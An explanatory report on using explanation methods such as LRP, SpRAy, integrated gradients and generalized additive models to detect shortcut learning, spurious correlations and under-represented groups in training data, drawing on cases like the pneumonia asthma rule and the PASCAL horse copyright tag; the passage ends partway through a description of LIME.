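# Using explanations to find spurious correlations and under-represented groups in training data

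## How training data make a deployed model fail, and what explanations can show

To build a supervised machine-learning model, developers collect inputs, such as photographs or patient records, and label each with the answer they want. They then run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs closely match the labels, and measure its accuracy on test data kept out of training. In most projects, the training and test data come from one collection split in two, so any peculiarity of that collection appears in both. A model that depends on the peculiarity does well on the test data but fails on data gathered elsewhere. Average test accuracy can therefore overestimate how well a model generalises, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

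Explanations can reveal problems that an accuracy figure does not show. Most explanations in use are *post hoc explanations*, which a separate method computes after training to describe the model's behaviour. Suppose an explanation marks a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray and gives no weight to the lungs. The developers then have reason to suspect the model before any patient depends on it. They do not yet know whether the explanation is accurate, or whether the fault lies in the X-rays they collected, the way they trained the model, or somewhere else.

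### Sources of failure

A *spurious correlation* is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but has no stable connection to the task. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) call a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Some of these correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so even a perfectly representative sample of bird photographs would link watery backgrounds to waterbirds. Others arise from sampling, for example when every waterbird picture happens to carry the same photographer's signature.

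A spurious correlation can do harm only if the trained model relies on it. It is then called a *shortcut* or a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand questions but took its cues from the faces of the people asking. Many spurious correlations come from a *confounder*, a factor that affects both the input and the label. For example, a hospital would be a confounder if it stamped its X-rays and received unusually many pneumonia patients. The stamp and the disease would then occur together, although neither causes the other.

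*Under-representation* means that the training data contain too few examples of a group for the model to learn that group well. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this representation bias and note that it can occur even when the sample matches the population. A group that makes up 5% of the population makes up 5% of a perfectly drawn dataset, and that may be too few examples. Often the sample is also skewed. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled images, come from the United States, while 1% come from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on ImageNet do worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the photographs come from Pakistan or India.

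Labels can also be wrong. Some are accidental errors. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) cites a check of a thousand examples from a Google dataset of emotions in text, where about 30% of the labels checked were wrong. Other labels consistently measure the wrong thing, such as an interviewer's rating used as a measure of a candidate's actual ability.

A model can be faulty even when its training data are sound. A programming error can reset some of the trained parameters. Developers may also fit a single model to groups that need different ones, or choose a training method that widens the performance gap between groups. Suresh and Guttag call this last fault "learning bias" in a later version of their framework, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises.

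Finally, a sound model can fail on inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Distribution shift* is the general term for a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. These categories overlap, and a shift often reveals one of the other faults. Two invented examples illustrate this.

In the first, developers train a horse detector on 1,000 photographs, some of which carry a copyright tag.

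| | Tag | No tag |
|---|---|---|
| Horse photographs | 450 | 50 |
| Other photographs | 10 | 490 |

A rule that ignores the animal and answers "horse" whenever there is a tag is right about 450 of the 500 horses and 490 of the 500 other pictures, an accuracy of 94%. It gets the same 94% on a test set with the same proportions. If the tags are removed, the rule always answers "not a horse", which is right for all 500 other pictures and wrong for all 500 horses, so accuracy drops to 50%. A real horse classifier, described in the next section, relied on such a tag.

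In the second example, the model makes errors on 30% of the people in one group and 5% of everyone else, though no misleading feature causes the errors. The group makes up 2% of the test data, so the total error is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.5%. It makes up 40% of the product's users, so their total error is 0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 5% = 15%. The model is no worse for either group than it was before release, but the total rises because the group's share is larger. The test average concealed the difference between the two error rates. Suresh and Guttag use the term "evaluation bias" for this kind of mismatch between the people in the test data and the people who use the product.

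The remedy is to report accuracy separately for each *slice*, a subset of the data whose members share a describable property, and to watch *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Here worst-group accuracy was 70% from the start. That estimate would have been rough, because a test set of 1,000 people includes only 20 members of the group, so the 30% error rate is based on six errors.

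### Families of explanation

*Feature attribution* scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. Let f(x) be the model's score for "horse" and xᵢ one component of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. The simplest attribution is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes with that component. A widely used refinement, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x̄, for instance a black image, and adds up the gradients along a straight path from there to the real input:

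IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

A toy model computes f = 3 × tag + 1 × mane. When a picture with both features is compared to a baseline with neither, the tag receives a score of 3 and the mane a score of 1, which add up to the model's output of 4. Such scores form a heat map, also called a saliency map, when drawn over a photograph.

A *concept-based explanation* measures how far a prediction depends on something a person has defined, such as stripes. In the method TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the investigator collects images that show stripes and images that do not, passes both sets through the network, and fits a linear classifier that separates them by their activations at some inner layer. The classifier's weights give a direction v that stands for "stripes". The dependence of the zebra score on stripes is then the slope of that score along v:

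S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the layer's activation for the image x and h is the part of the network that turns activations into the score. The method answers only for concepts that somebody thought to collect.

A *counterfactual explanation* is an input changed just enough to alter the model's output. For an input x, it is the x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) among inputs that the model classifies differently from x. If erasing the tag is enough to change "horse" to "not a horse", comparing the two pictures shows the shortcut.

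*Training data attribution* moves from the input to the examples the model learned from, and estimates how much each contributed to a prediction or an error. The classic tool is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017 and which Adebayo derives step by step. Give the training example zᵢ slightly more weight, and the fitted parameters shift by −H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ) per unit of weight. Here ∇ℓ(zᵢ) is the gradient of the loss (the measure of error) on that example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The chain rule converts this shift into a change in the loss on a test example zₜ:

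I(zᵢ, zₜ) = −∇ℓ(zₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ)

A positive value means that extra weight on zᵢ would increase the error on zₜ. The derivation assumes a smooth and strictly convex loss, which deep networks do not have. H is also too large to invert directly for a model with millions of parameters, so in practice the rankings are approximations.

Experiments can partly show which family of explanation methods suits which fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in an image classifier that told birds from dogs. When they pasted every bird onto sky and every dog onto bamboo forest, the heat maps highlighted the background. When they gave 10% of the training examples the wrong label, the heat map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the one from a model that had learned the right label. Methods that rank the training examples do better on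 mislabelling, since Adebayo found that they place mislabelled examples high on the list, where a person can check them.

The last family needs no separate method, because the model is *readable by design*. A generalized additive model predicts with a sum of terms, each depending on one feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, here the probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which the features' contributions add. For probabilities, that scale is the logarithm of the odds. Each fⱼ is a curve that a person can plot and inspect. A variant called GA2M adds terms for selected pairs of features, and a person can view each of these terms as a heat map.

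### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project on the cost of health care that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method (AUC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking of patients by risk). A less accurate system, which learned readable if-then rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

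Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but when the team asked them about the rule, they did not dismiss it as a computing error. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) notes in lecture slides that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. The model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death, which was a result of the treatment. If a hospital had used the model's predictions to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatics the care that had reduced their deaths.

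Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. It scored an AUC of 0.857 on the test patients, slightly ahead of random forests at 0.846 and logistic regression at 0.843. The asthma pattern appeared again, but because asthma has its own term in the model, an expert can set that term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the rest of the model. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and with a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same mechanism but had not confirmed it.

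A rule, and later a graph, made the fault visible because each showed the effect of asthma separately, and people could read it without having suspected asthma beforehand. The accuracy figure could not have exposed the fault, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients and so the rule improved the predictions. More records from the same hospitals would also have supported the rule.

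To see the rule as a fault, a reader had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, that hospitals respond with intensive care, and that the model's output would help decide who got that care. The reader could not learn any of this from the model. Whether the rule is a fault also depends on how the model is used. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who need to know how patients fare under existing care, but unfit for treatment decisions until somebody repairs it.

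The evidence is weak on two points. The account of intensive care came from the doctors' reasoning, and in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's summary of the episode, they call the rule only "probably" a true pattern. Also, no one showed that the neural networks had learned the rule. The 2015 paper treats this as certain because the networks had the same data, but the 2017 slides say only "probably". The project rejected the networks anyway, mainly because of concern about what else they might have learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home.

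### Three inferences behind a diagnosis

An investigator has to establish that the model uses a feature, that the feature is spurious, and that the data are the cause before concluding from an explanation that the training data are at fault. Evidence for one of these claims is seldom enough to establish the next.

In an additive model, one can see whether the model uses a feature by looking at that feature's term. With a heat map, one has to infer it, and the inference is sometimes bad. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that five popular attribution methods highlighted a watermark whether or not the model had learned to rely on it. A more direct test is to change only the feature and see whether the output changes.

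Even a feature that passes this test may be statistically unrelated to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two features. The first is X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the quantity to predict, and the second is X₂, which is noise independent of Y. The best linear model is X₁ + X₂, which recovers Y exactly. It gives both features equal weight and loses accuracy if X₂ is deleted, although X₂ alone carries no information about Y. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

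Suppressors arise in ordinary medical data. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood-pressure reading. An auditor who sees the weight on age, mistakes it for a bias and removes it will make the model worse. Haufe and colleagues stress that readable models share the problem, because nobody can interpret a weight or a curve without knowing how the features depend on one another. People can see what a readable model computes, but advocates of such models sometimes suggest that people can learn more than this from them.

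*The feature is spurious.* In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveys how machine-learning researchers use the word and finds that few apply that definition. Researchers instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a human would use it, and whether it does harm.

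These tests can give very different results for the same correlation, as the asthma example shows. Asthma is relevant to pneumonia, and its link with survival would generalise to any hospital with the same admission practice. Yet no doctor would read asthma as a sign of safety, and acting on the correlation could kill a patient. The correlation also doesn't meet the statistical definition of spurious, because asthma did lead to better survival, through intensive care. Intensive care is therefore strictly a mediator between asthma and survival, not a confounder.

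Adebayo proposes a criterion that a developer can compute, under which a feature is spurious if its correlation with the label differs between two sources of data by more than a chosen tolerance. If a hospital tag correlates with pneumonia at 0.8 in one hospital and at 0.0 in another, the tag is spurious for any tolerance below 0.8. The criterion fits well with *external validation*, which means testing a model on data from a source not used in its training. It would catch the horse tag, but it would probably have missed the asthma rule, because a second hospital that also sent its asthmatics to intensive care would have shown the same correlation. Stability across sources is useful evidence, but deciding whether a model should rely on a feature also requires knowing what the model is for.

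Training data can cause similar failures for different reasons. Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects more pictures of women, and the gap shrinks. Her colleague's model rates women as less suitable job candidates. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes, because his labels are human ratings that are already prejudiced against women. The engineers learn that the causes differ only when they try the same fix.

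Whether a model relies on spurious features depends on the training procedure as well as the data. Steinmann and colleagues observe that most datasets contain the relevant features alongside the spurious ones, so a model could in principle learn the task properly. But standard training rewards low error regardless of which features produce it, and tends to favour features that are easier to learn or less noisy. To separate the effects of data and procedure, an investigator has to change one and hold the other fixed, either by retraining the same model on repaired data or by training a different model on the same data. An explanation of a single trained model does not provide this comparison.

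### Why missing examples do not appear in an attribution

Under-representation is harder to find with explanations than a spurious correlation is. An attribution divides the model's output for one input among the parts of that input. If the model used a tag in the picture, the heat map can show the tag's score, but training examples that nobody collected are not part of the picture and so have no score.

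In the second invented example, a heat map for a face from the group with 30% error may cover the eyes and mouth, where a developer would want it. The model can still get the answer wrong because its training data contain too few such faces for it to learn how those features vary. Training data attribution has a similar limit because it ranks only existing examples and cannot show the missing ones. It may return a list of people who look nothing like the person in the test picture, which hints that closer matches are missing from the training data.

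Explanations can give indirect evidence of gaps in the training data. In the horse table, an attribution that exposes the model's reliance on the tag also suggests collecting more pictures for two small groups, the 50 horses without a tag and the 10 other pictures with one. In the pneumonia model, the curve for heart rate barely changed between 40 and 120 beats per minute. This looked odd, so Caruana and colleagues checked the records and found no patient with a recorded rate in that range, apparently because every normal rate had been coded as zero. A graph of one term can look strange where data are absent because it covers all values of a feature, whereas a heat map covers only a single photograph and can't show a gap in this way.

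The direct way to find under-representation is to count the training examples in each group and measure the model's error on each group. Both steps require knowing which group each example belongs to. Delzer and Bender note that group labels are rarely available and that adding them by hand is often infeasible.

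## Horse photographs recognised by a copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that computer-vision researchers used for years to compare classifiers for twenty kinds of object, including people, cars, boats and horses. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used it to compare a Fisher vector classifier with a newer design, a deep neural network. The Fisher vector classifier computes statistics of small patches of an image and passes them to a linear model. The neural network was pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the PASCAL classes.

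Over all twenty classes, the network had a mean average precision of 72%, compared with 60% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain the object above those that do not. On sheep, the network scored 74% and the Fisher vector classifier 50%. On horses they were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%, so the test scores were no reason to distrust either of them.

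For one horse photograph, the network's heat map covered the animal, while nearly all the weight in the Fisher vector heat map fell in the bottom-left corner, where the researchers found a small copyright tag. The same corner stood out when they averaged the Fisher vector maps over many horse pictures. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) returned to the case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures, in both the training and test sets. The tagged pictures came from one horse-themed online archive. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags, though the benchmark had been in use for almost a decade.

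Four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the tag alone cannot account for a score of 80%. Many of the untagged pictures came from riding competitions, and in those the classifier relied heavily on the hurdles.

### Tracing a score back to the pixels

The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a form of feature attribution that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Unlike a gradient, LRP divides up the score itself. It starts at the output, whose relevance equals the score f(x), and works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

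Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, usually the activation of i times the weight of the connection. The sum in the denominator runs over all the units k that feed j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the score. Positive relevance counts for the class and negative relevance against it.

Suppose a toy network has two inputs, a tag and a mane, both equal to 1. Hidden unit A computes 3 × tag + 1 × mane = 4, hidden unit B computes 1 × mane = 1, and the horse score is 2 × A + 1 × B = 9. Working backwards, the method assigns 8 of the 9 points to A and 1 to B. The tag supplied three-quarters of A's input, so it gets 6 of A's 8 points. The mane gets the other 2, plus the 1 from B, so the heat map shows 6 for the tag and 3 for the mane.

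In real networks, positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which leaves a denominator close to zero and makes the relevances extremely large. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, but the relevances then no longer sum exactly to the score. The αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. For the Fisher vector classifier, the last step spreads the relevance of each image patch evenly over its pixels, so the classifier's maps are coarser than the network's.

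Bach, Montavon and colleagues tested the maps by overwriting regions of a picture with noise, starting with the most relevant. The score fell faster than when they overwrote regions in random order. This is a weak test, because a map that only marked conspicuous parts of the picture might also do better than a random order.

### Removing the tag and adding it

Editing the tag gave better evidence. When the researchers erased it from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner of its heat map vanished, and the rest of the map stayed as it was. The same edit hardly changed the network's output or heat map.

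Lapuschkin and colleagues then added the copyright tag to a picture without a horse. They placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the classifier correctly detected no horse until they added the tag. This is stronger evidence than the first edit, because erasing part of a picture can disturb a classifier in other ways, and here there was no horse to detect. The meadow may have helped, so this one picture does not establish that adding a tag to a car on a city street would have the same effect. The paper illustrates its edits with individual pictures and gives no success rate.

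A third check used the whole test set and needed no editing of the pictures. The researchers split the horse pictures into those with the tag and those without, and measured what share of each group the classifiers detected. The Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the tagged horses, while the network did about equally well on both groups. Such comparisons can mislead when features occur together. For example, the network did better on pictures with hurdles, yet its heat maps covered the horse and rider. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse head-on in mid-jump, and that pose may explain the better detection.

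The tag was in the data, but only the Fisher vector model depended on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons. The Fisher vector method divides each picture into a fixed grid and computes separate statistics for each cell, so it can easily exploit a mark that always appears in the same corner. The network had also been trained on many more animals in ImageNet, including zebras and sorrel horses, before it was trained on the small PASCAL collection. Their comparison cannot show which reason matters more, because the models differed in both design and training data. Pre-training also does not always prevent shortcuts, because models can learn them while pre-training on unlabelled images.

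The same classifier had a similar weakness with boats, which it recognised by the water in the lower half of the picture. It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Boats are usually found on water, whereas the copyright tag was in the horse photographs only because of how they were collected, but relying on either cue would cause errors for a user whose pictures lacked it.

### Sorting many heat maps at once

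Somebody had to look at the right heat map to notice the tag. To rely less on luck, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heat maps of a whole class into clusters. If a model recognises some horses by their shape and others by a tag, the two kinds of heat map should fall into separate clusters.

SpRAy first computes an LRP map for every picture in the class and shrinks it, in this study to 20 × 20 cells. It then links each map to the maps most similar to it, which gives a network of neighbours. Let W be the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and D the diagonal matrix that counts each map's links. The method examines the eigenvalues of

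L = D − W

because the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Take four maps linked in two separate pairs. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two pairs. Real clusters usually have a few links between them, so the first eigenvalues are only close to zero, and the analyst looks for the jump that follows. (The study used a normalised version of L so that classes of different sizes could be compared.) A clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group, and a person looks at examples from each group to work out what they share.

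For the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps of horse photographs, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and fourth. The four groups corresponded to a horse with its rider, a copyright tag in a portrait-format photograph, a copyright tag in a landscape-format photograph, and hurdles with other signs of a riding competition. The raw photographs formed a single dense cluster, so sorting them directly would have missed the tag. The network's heat maps also formed a single dense cluster.

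The researchers already knew about this fault. Using SpRAy, they also found a new one in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network accepts only square inputs, so they had filled out each training picture by repeating its border pixels. Around aeroplanes the border is mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use the resulting blue margins as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all twenty classes by hand. When they changed the way they filled the margins, the network's output changed strongly. A search through the original photographs would not have found the fault, because the margins were added afterwards.

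### Watermarks on cats and dogs

A heat map can highlight a tag because the model relies on it, or because the tag is bright and full of sharp edges. The horse study could not distinguish these explanations. Doing so would have required a second model of the same kind, trained on pictures whose tags were unrelated to the label.

Clark and colleagues made this comparison with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They watermarked some pictures with a pale, translucent logo over the upper part and prepared three versions of the data. In the class-dependent version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, and in the last version none did. For each version they trained 25 convolutional networks, a standard design for images, and tested them on all three kinds of data. The table gives the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC of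 the pneumonia models.

| Watermarks in training | Tested on class-dependent data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows the effect of a shortcut. The networks trained on class-dependent watermarks scored highest when the watermark predicted the class, but their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it did not. The scores of the networks trained on balanced watermarks hardly changed. A useful heat map should distinguish these two kinds of network.

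Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods, including the ε and αβ versions of LRP, on every test picture with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 without a watermark and, whichever data the network had learned from, about 2 with one. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been class-dependent or balanced in training explained 2% or 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained on pictures without watermarks.

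An edge-detection filter, which has no access to any model, also marked the watermark. In a further experiment, which pointed to a cause for some of the methods, Clark and colleagues reversed the brightness scale so that bright pixels were stored as low numbers and dark pixels as high ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. But with LRP-ε and one other method, the watermarked area now received less importance than the same area without a watermark.

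This may follow from the LRP formula, in which a unit's contribution is its activation times a weight. A pixel stored as zero therefore receives no relevance, whatever the model has learned about it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had run into this property when they applied LRP to networks that play Atari games, where the black background has the value zero, and had switched to a different rule for the lowest layer. After the reversal, the αβ version of LRP and a method called deconvolution still gave the watermark extra importance, which is more consistent with sensitivity to edges than to stored values.

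The result was similar for lightness, a feature with no edges. In a second study, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, the researchers darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. The AUROC of networks trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. Four of the five attribution methods gave more importance to lightness in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. Only deconvolution gave different results for the networks that had learned the shortcut.

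### What the horse finding still rests on

The edited pictures and the higher detection rate for tagged horses are enough to support the claim that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, even without the heat map. Clark and colleagues dispute neither finding. Their own evidence that some of the networks relied on the watermark is similar, since those networks performed worse once the watermark stopped predicting the class.

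We can no longer conclude that a model relies on the tag because the heat map marks it. In the horse case the heat map gave a correct lead, but the balanced networks would have given a developer the same lead, and it would have been a false alarm. Clark and colleagues warn that acting on such a false alarm could lower accuracy, because the watermark may be a suppressor that helps the network recognise the animal underneath. Tags planted in medical images have also produced false alarms.

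The original study produced heat maps of the same tagged photograph for the Fisher vector classifier and the neural network, and only the Fisher vector map highlighted the tag. If bright edges alone were enough to make a map highlight the tag, the network's map should have highlighted it too, which suggests that conspicuousness isn't the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers used different LRP rules for the two models, and the network worked from smaller versions of the pictures, in which a small tag is harder to make out.

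The test by Clark and colleagues may also understate how much information a heat map contains. They took absolute values before averaging, so their ratio does not show whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". A network with the shortcut should treat the watermark as evidence for "dog", and a person reading a signed map could notice that. Delzer and Bender show signed LRP maps for a network that had learned to link a bold watermark with smiling faces. The watermark counts towards "smiling" and against "not smiling" in these maps. Delzer and Bender did not train a matching network on uninformative watermarks, so it is still unknown whether signed maps would pass the cat-and-dog test.

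The 3% figure must also understate the effect on watermarked pictures, because it is a share of the variation over all test pictures. Half of those had no watermark, and in them the training data made almost no visible difference to the ratio. Even on watermarked pictures, the effect was too small to be of much use, because the scores of the class-dependent and balanced networks overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart by eye. The exception was LRP-αβ, which gave visibly higher scores for the class-dependent networks.

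Clark and colleagues tested one standard network design with default settings and no Fisher vector classifier, so other combinations might do better. There seems to have been no published reply to their paper by early December 2026. Until someone shows that a combination passes their test, an LRP map is only a reason to edit the picture and measure the output again.

### Recovering hidden groups with SpRAy

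SpRAy could also supply group labels, which many methods for repairing a shortcut need but developers rarely have. If it separates pictures that the model classifies by a tag from those it classifies by the animal, each picture's cluster could serve as its group label.

Delzer and Bender tested this under hard conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 pictures for training and validation, divided equally between classes A and B, and a misleading feature with two values, 0 and 1. In the *symmetric* version, 98% of class A had value 0 and 98% of class B had value 1, which left only ten pictures in each exceptional group. In the *asymmetric* version, class A was evenly split and only ten pictures in class B had value 1. They used a fifth dataset, of microscope images of ovarian follicles, without changing it.

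The table gives the accuracy of SpRAy's labels, meaning the percentage of the pictures it placed in each group whose feature value was right.

| Dataset and misleading feature | A, value 0 | A, value 1 | B, value 0 | B, value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 99.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 99.2 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Smiling faces (boldness of a watermark), symmetric | 99.1 | 20.0 | 58.3 | 99.4 |
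| Smiling faces, asymmetric | none | none | none | none |
| Blond hair (gender), both versions | none | none | none | none |
| Breast cancer tissue (hospital's colour cast), symmetric | none | none | 72.7 | 99.6 |
| Breast cancer tissue, asymmetric | 71.3 | 64.5 | 99.8 | 81.8 |
| Ovarian follicles (size) | 87.3 | 76.1 | 63.4 | 96.5 |

"None" means Delzer and Bender could not obtain usable labels. Only the artificial squares consistently gave good labels. SpRAy scored 20% for smiling faces because it put 30 pictures into a group that really had ten members, and six of the 30 belonged there. The high percentages in the large groups are little evidence that a method works, since giving every picture the majority value of its class would score 98% there.

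The watermark result surprised Delzer and Bender, because SpRAy's original success was finding a copyright tag on horse photographs. But that tag was either present or absent, and it appeared on a fifth of the pictures. Their watermark was on every face and varied continuously in boldness, and each exceptional group made up 1% of the data.

Even these labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers plotted the heat maps in two dimensions and drew boundaries around the clusters by hand. They tried many settings and knew which feature they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

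In some of its failures, SpRAy found patterns other than the feature the researchers had planted. In the tissue images, it picked out a few pictures with a black bar across them, all in class A. In the hair dataset, it grouped people by background colour. Both were probably accidental correlations in the small samples. A developer looking for unknown faults would want to know about them, but they were no use for labelling the planted feature.

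### Repairs that depended on the labels

Delzer and Bender then repaired the same faulty networks twice, once with the true group labels and once with SpRAy's. Four of their methods need such labels:

- DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group.
- Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) continues training with extra weight on the groups that have the largest errors.
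- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's inner activations that stands for the misleading feature, much as TCAV does for stripes, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC leaves that direction in place and trains the network to be less sensitive to it.

The next table shows the average of the four groups' test accuracies, in per cent. The first figure in each pair is for true labels and the second is for SpRAy's labels.

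| Dataset | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
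| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

SpRAy's labels gave a worse result than the true ones in 14 of the 20 pairs. RR-ClArC was affected most. On the follicles, accuracy started at 72.5%, and RR-ClArC raised it to 79.8% with the true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's.

Averages don't show all of the damage. On the tissue images, worst-group accuracy was 42.1% before any repair. With the true labels, all four methods raised it, and Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. With SpRAy's labels, DFR still raised it, but Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC lowered it to between 32% and 39%.

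SpRAy's labels did better than the true ones in five of the 20 pairs. Chance probably explains this better than the labels do. In most of the datasets, the validation set held only two pictures from each exceptional group, too few to choose the best version of a repaired network reliably.

A fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It generates counterfactual pictures, and a teacher decides whether the true class has changed along with the network's prediction. If only the watermark has changed, CFKD adds the picture to the training data with its original label. CFKD reached 94.5% on the symmetric squares, 79.6% on the symmetric smiling faces and 83.9% on the follicles, higher than every other method on all three. On the asymmetric tissue images, it did not change the average but lowered worst-group accuracy to 36.2%.

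The teacher in these experiments was a second network, trained on data without the spurious correlation. A developer who had such a network would have little need to repair the first one, so in practice the teacher would be a human expert. At four counterfactuals per picture, the expert would have to make 4,000 judgements for a dataset of 1,000 pictures. Labelling the misleading feature directly would take only 1,000 judgements, but the expert would first have to know what the feature was.

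## Wolves, huskies and dog breeds: do people notice an unknown shortcut?

The researchers who found the copyright tag knew their classifiers well and had computed the heat maps themselves. But a developer or buyer often receives a finished model from someone else and has to judge from a few predictions and explanations whether it is fit for use, without knowing what might be wrong with it. Several groups have studied this situation by planting a shortcut in a model, showing people explanations of its predictions, and recording whether they notice the shortcut.

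### Snow behind the wolves

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports the best-known experiment and introduces LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a feature attribution method that needs no access to the inside of a model. LIME changes the input many times, records how the output responds, and fits a simple model to the results.

For a photograph x, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It then makes many altered copies z, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the classifier f on every copy. Finally it fits a linear model g, whose inputs z′ are 1 for each visible patch and 0 for each grey one, by minimising

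Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a measure of distance and σ sets how fast the weight π falls as that distance grows, so copies that resemble the original count most. The explanation is the weights of g, and LIME limits how many patches can have a non-zero weight to keep it short.

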